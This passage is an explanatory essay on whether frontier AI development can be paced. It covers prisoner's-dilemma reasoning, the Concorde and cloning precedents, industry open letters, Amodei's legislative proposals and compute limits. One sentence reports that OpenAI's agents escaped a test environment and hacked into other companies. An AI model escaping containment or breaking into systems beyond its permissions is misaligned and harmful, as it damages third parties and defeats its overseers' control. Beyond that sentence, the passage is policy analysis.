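Determinists can accept that people make the decisions and still argue that competition punishes anyone who decides to stop. This is a better argument than the one Lanier attacked. Joe Benton, who left one of Anthropic's safety teams in September, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are caught in such a race. Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale* quotes him as saying that if a company stops, less conscientious ones take its place, and if it continues, it may help cause enormous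 harm.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the situation its usual name. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. With invented numbers, a company's payoff might look like this:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

Racing is worth one point more in either column, so both companies race and get 1, although both would get 3 by slowing down.

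The conclusion depends on the payoffs. If a company expects that racing alone would lead to an accident bad enough to cut its own payoff from 4 to 2, its best choice is to slow down as long as its rival does too. The two companies then only need to trust each other to slow down.

Even with the original numbers, companies that meet again and again can keep an agreement. Let δ be the weight a company gives to next month compared with this one, and let k be the number of months before its rival discovers that it has cheated and starts racing for good. Keeping the promise pays if

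δ^k ≥ (4 − 3) / (4 − 1) = 1/3

With δ at 0.9, the rival has to discover secret racing within ten months. Inspection therefore matters a great deal, and Amodei's plan begins with it. But the formula assumes that the rival can still retaliate. If a few months of secret racing gave one company a permanent lead, the threat of retaliation would not deter it. A strong software feedback loop might create such a lead.

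David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, thinks the leading AI companies are freer to slow down than they admit. "You guys are the frontier," he told Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints. He says they have a duopoly and a widening lead, and need nobody's permission. He has a point, since two companies can agree more easily than twenty. But a joint slowdown might break antitrust law, and if only the leader slows down, its lead shrinks.

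Rivalry between states is harder to escape because the US and Chinese governments each suspect that a slowdown would mainly help the other. Trump answered Amodei that "whoever wins with AI wins", as quoted in TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

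### Supersonic airliners

Competition does not make every feasible technology unstoppable. States raced to build supersonic airliners, partly for prestige, but the aircraft never became common. The Soviet Tu-144 flew two months before Concorde, and American supporters of a rival aircraft warned that the country would fall behind. Congress still stopped funding the American project in 1971, and two years later US regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 entered airline service, and the Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year.

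Like Concorde, AI needs huge investments from a few organisations before anyone knows what the product will earn, and its data centres, like airliners, are hard to hide. But AI is in much greater demand. Concorde burned a lot of fuel to save a small number of rich passengers a few hours, while AI companies can't get enough chips to serve their customers. Supersonic travel, like the airspeed record, stalled largely because too few people would pay for it. A collapse in investment could stall AI too, but that hasn't happened yet.

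The restraint wasn't permanent either. In June 2025 Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban on supersonic flight over land, and companies are again developing supersonic aircraft.

### Human cloning

Human reproductive cloning is a clearer case of people refusing a technology. In 1996 Scottish researchers produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, after 277 attempts. Many countries soon banned the cloning of human babies, though there is still no binding worldwide treaty and the United States has no federal ban. Chinese researchers reported in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys, so human cloning is probably feasible, but nobody has produced a verified human clone.

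The restraint on human cloning counts against the claim that somebody will always build whatever can be built, but the temptation to clone was weak. A country without clones doesn't lose wars or markets, so its payoffs differ greatly from those in the table. If one rogue clinic cloned a human, others wouldn't be forced to follow. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke a similar taboo in 2018, when he announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited. He went to prison, and other countries felt no pressure to edit babies. By contrast, if one AI company secretly broke an agreement and pulled ahead, its rivals would have a strong reason to break it too.

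Cloning is a useful precedent in one respect, because most governments banned a particular use but let some of the underlying research continue. Scientists still clone animals and make stem cells from cloned human embryos. Amodei's proposal for AI is similarly narrow, as it would restrict using new models to build their successors but leave most other uses alone.

Neither precedent involved both strong demand and strong rivalry, and AI has both. The precedents show that feasible technologies don't always spread, but they are weak evidence that governments could restrain AI.

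### From an open letter to a proposed law

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to work with other countries on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in CNN, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026).

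CNN's headline goes further than the letter. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories want the means to slow down if that ever becomes necessary. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz supports preparing early because companies and governments that wait until they need to cooperate may find that they can't.

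Amodei had earlier prepared for a slowdown, but in September he called for one in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, limits agreed among companies in democracies, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed the general direction. At the end of the month, six companies and Trump signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

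On 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Under the speed limit, developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

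His critics disagree about what is wrong with the plan. Sacks calls it regulatory capture, because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but makers of small specialised models can't. Others find it too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who says nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Charlie Bullock of LawAI likes much of the essay but points out that the only federal bill Anthropic has promoted was far weaker. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until federal rules exist.

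By early December, companies had adopted some measures voluntarily, but Congress had passed none of the proposed laws:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Anthropic has begun; OpenAI has promised to follow |
| White House accord | Signed by six companies, voluntary |
| 14-day wait before new models help build others | Anthropic says it will adopt it |
| Delay of Anthropic's next model | Training moved from November to January at the earliest |
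| 60- to 90-day wait for all frontier companies | Proposal |
| Government power to block training or release | Proposal |
| Ban on superintelligence | Bill in Congress |

Commercial motives may explain part of this. Anthropic was about to sell shares when Amodei published his first essay, and an analyst told TheWrap that investors were being asked to pay for its reputation for safety. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) adds that the companies want to influence the rules they will have to follow. But delays cost money whatever the motive. OpenAI stopped training GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks, according to The Indian Express, and Anthropic has put off its next training run for at least six weeks. Leading companies can therefore stop for a few weeks without losing their position, but nobody has tested whether they could stop for a year.

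### How much a waiting period would slow progress

Anthropic's own wait is much shorter than the one Amodei recommends, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* points out. Even a long wait would cost less time than it seems to, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. If a new model makes research s times as fast as the old one did, a wait of w days delays the next generation by

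delay = w × (1 − 1/s)

The formula assumes that building the next generation takes longer than the wait. The values of s below are invented:

| Wait | Delay if s = 1.2 | Delay if s = 2 | Most rounds of feedback per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 days | 7 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 10 days | 30 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 15 days | 45 days | 4 |

Yoon is therefore probably right that the proposal would do little to slow progress while each model is only somewhat better at research than the last. It would matter far more in a rapid feedback loop, because it would set a minimum length for each round by law. Ord's objection to infinite growth relied on such a minimum. Companies might get around the law by improving their models in steps too small to trigger the wait.

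### Why limits on hardware depend on software

Governments can find and count chips, data centres and large training runs, so they can limit them more easily than ideas. How much such limits would slow AI depends on how quickly algorithms improve.

If governments froze the compute used in the largest training runs, effective compute would grow only as fast as algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency kept doubling every 13 months, Forethought's estimate for constant compute, effective compute would still rise about 25-fold in five years. If most software gains depend on growing compute, the increase would be much smaller, only about 1.5-fold at the 9% a year that Tadepalli quotes for gains that don't depend on scale. Both are far below the 3,100-fold growth that the recent trend would bring in training compute alone, but a 25-fold increase could still produce much more capable systems. To keep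 effective compute from growing, regulators would have to halve the permitted compute every 13 months in the first case and cut it by about 8% a year in the second.

The effect of a limit also depends on what it covers. A company barred from training larger models could use its spare chips for experiments and find better algorithms faster. A limit on the total number of chips would also restrict those experiments, and would slow software progress more if compute for experiments is the bottleneck.

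The same uncertainty affects Amodei's policy towards China. He wants to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible", as TechRadar quotes him, so that their companies can safely slow down. To protect that lead, he supports restrictions on exports of advanced chips and measures against copying American models, according to The Indian Express. Chip restrictions protect the lead well if better algorithms need ever more compute. But if algorithms keep improving on old hardware, Chinese companies can catch up using the chips they already have, and American companies have less time to slow down safely.
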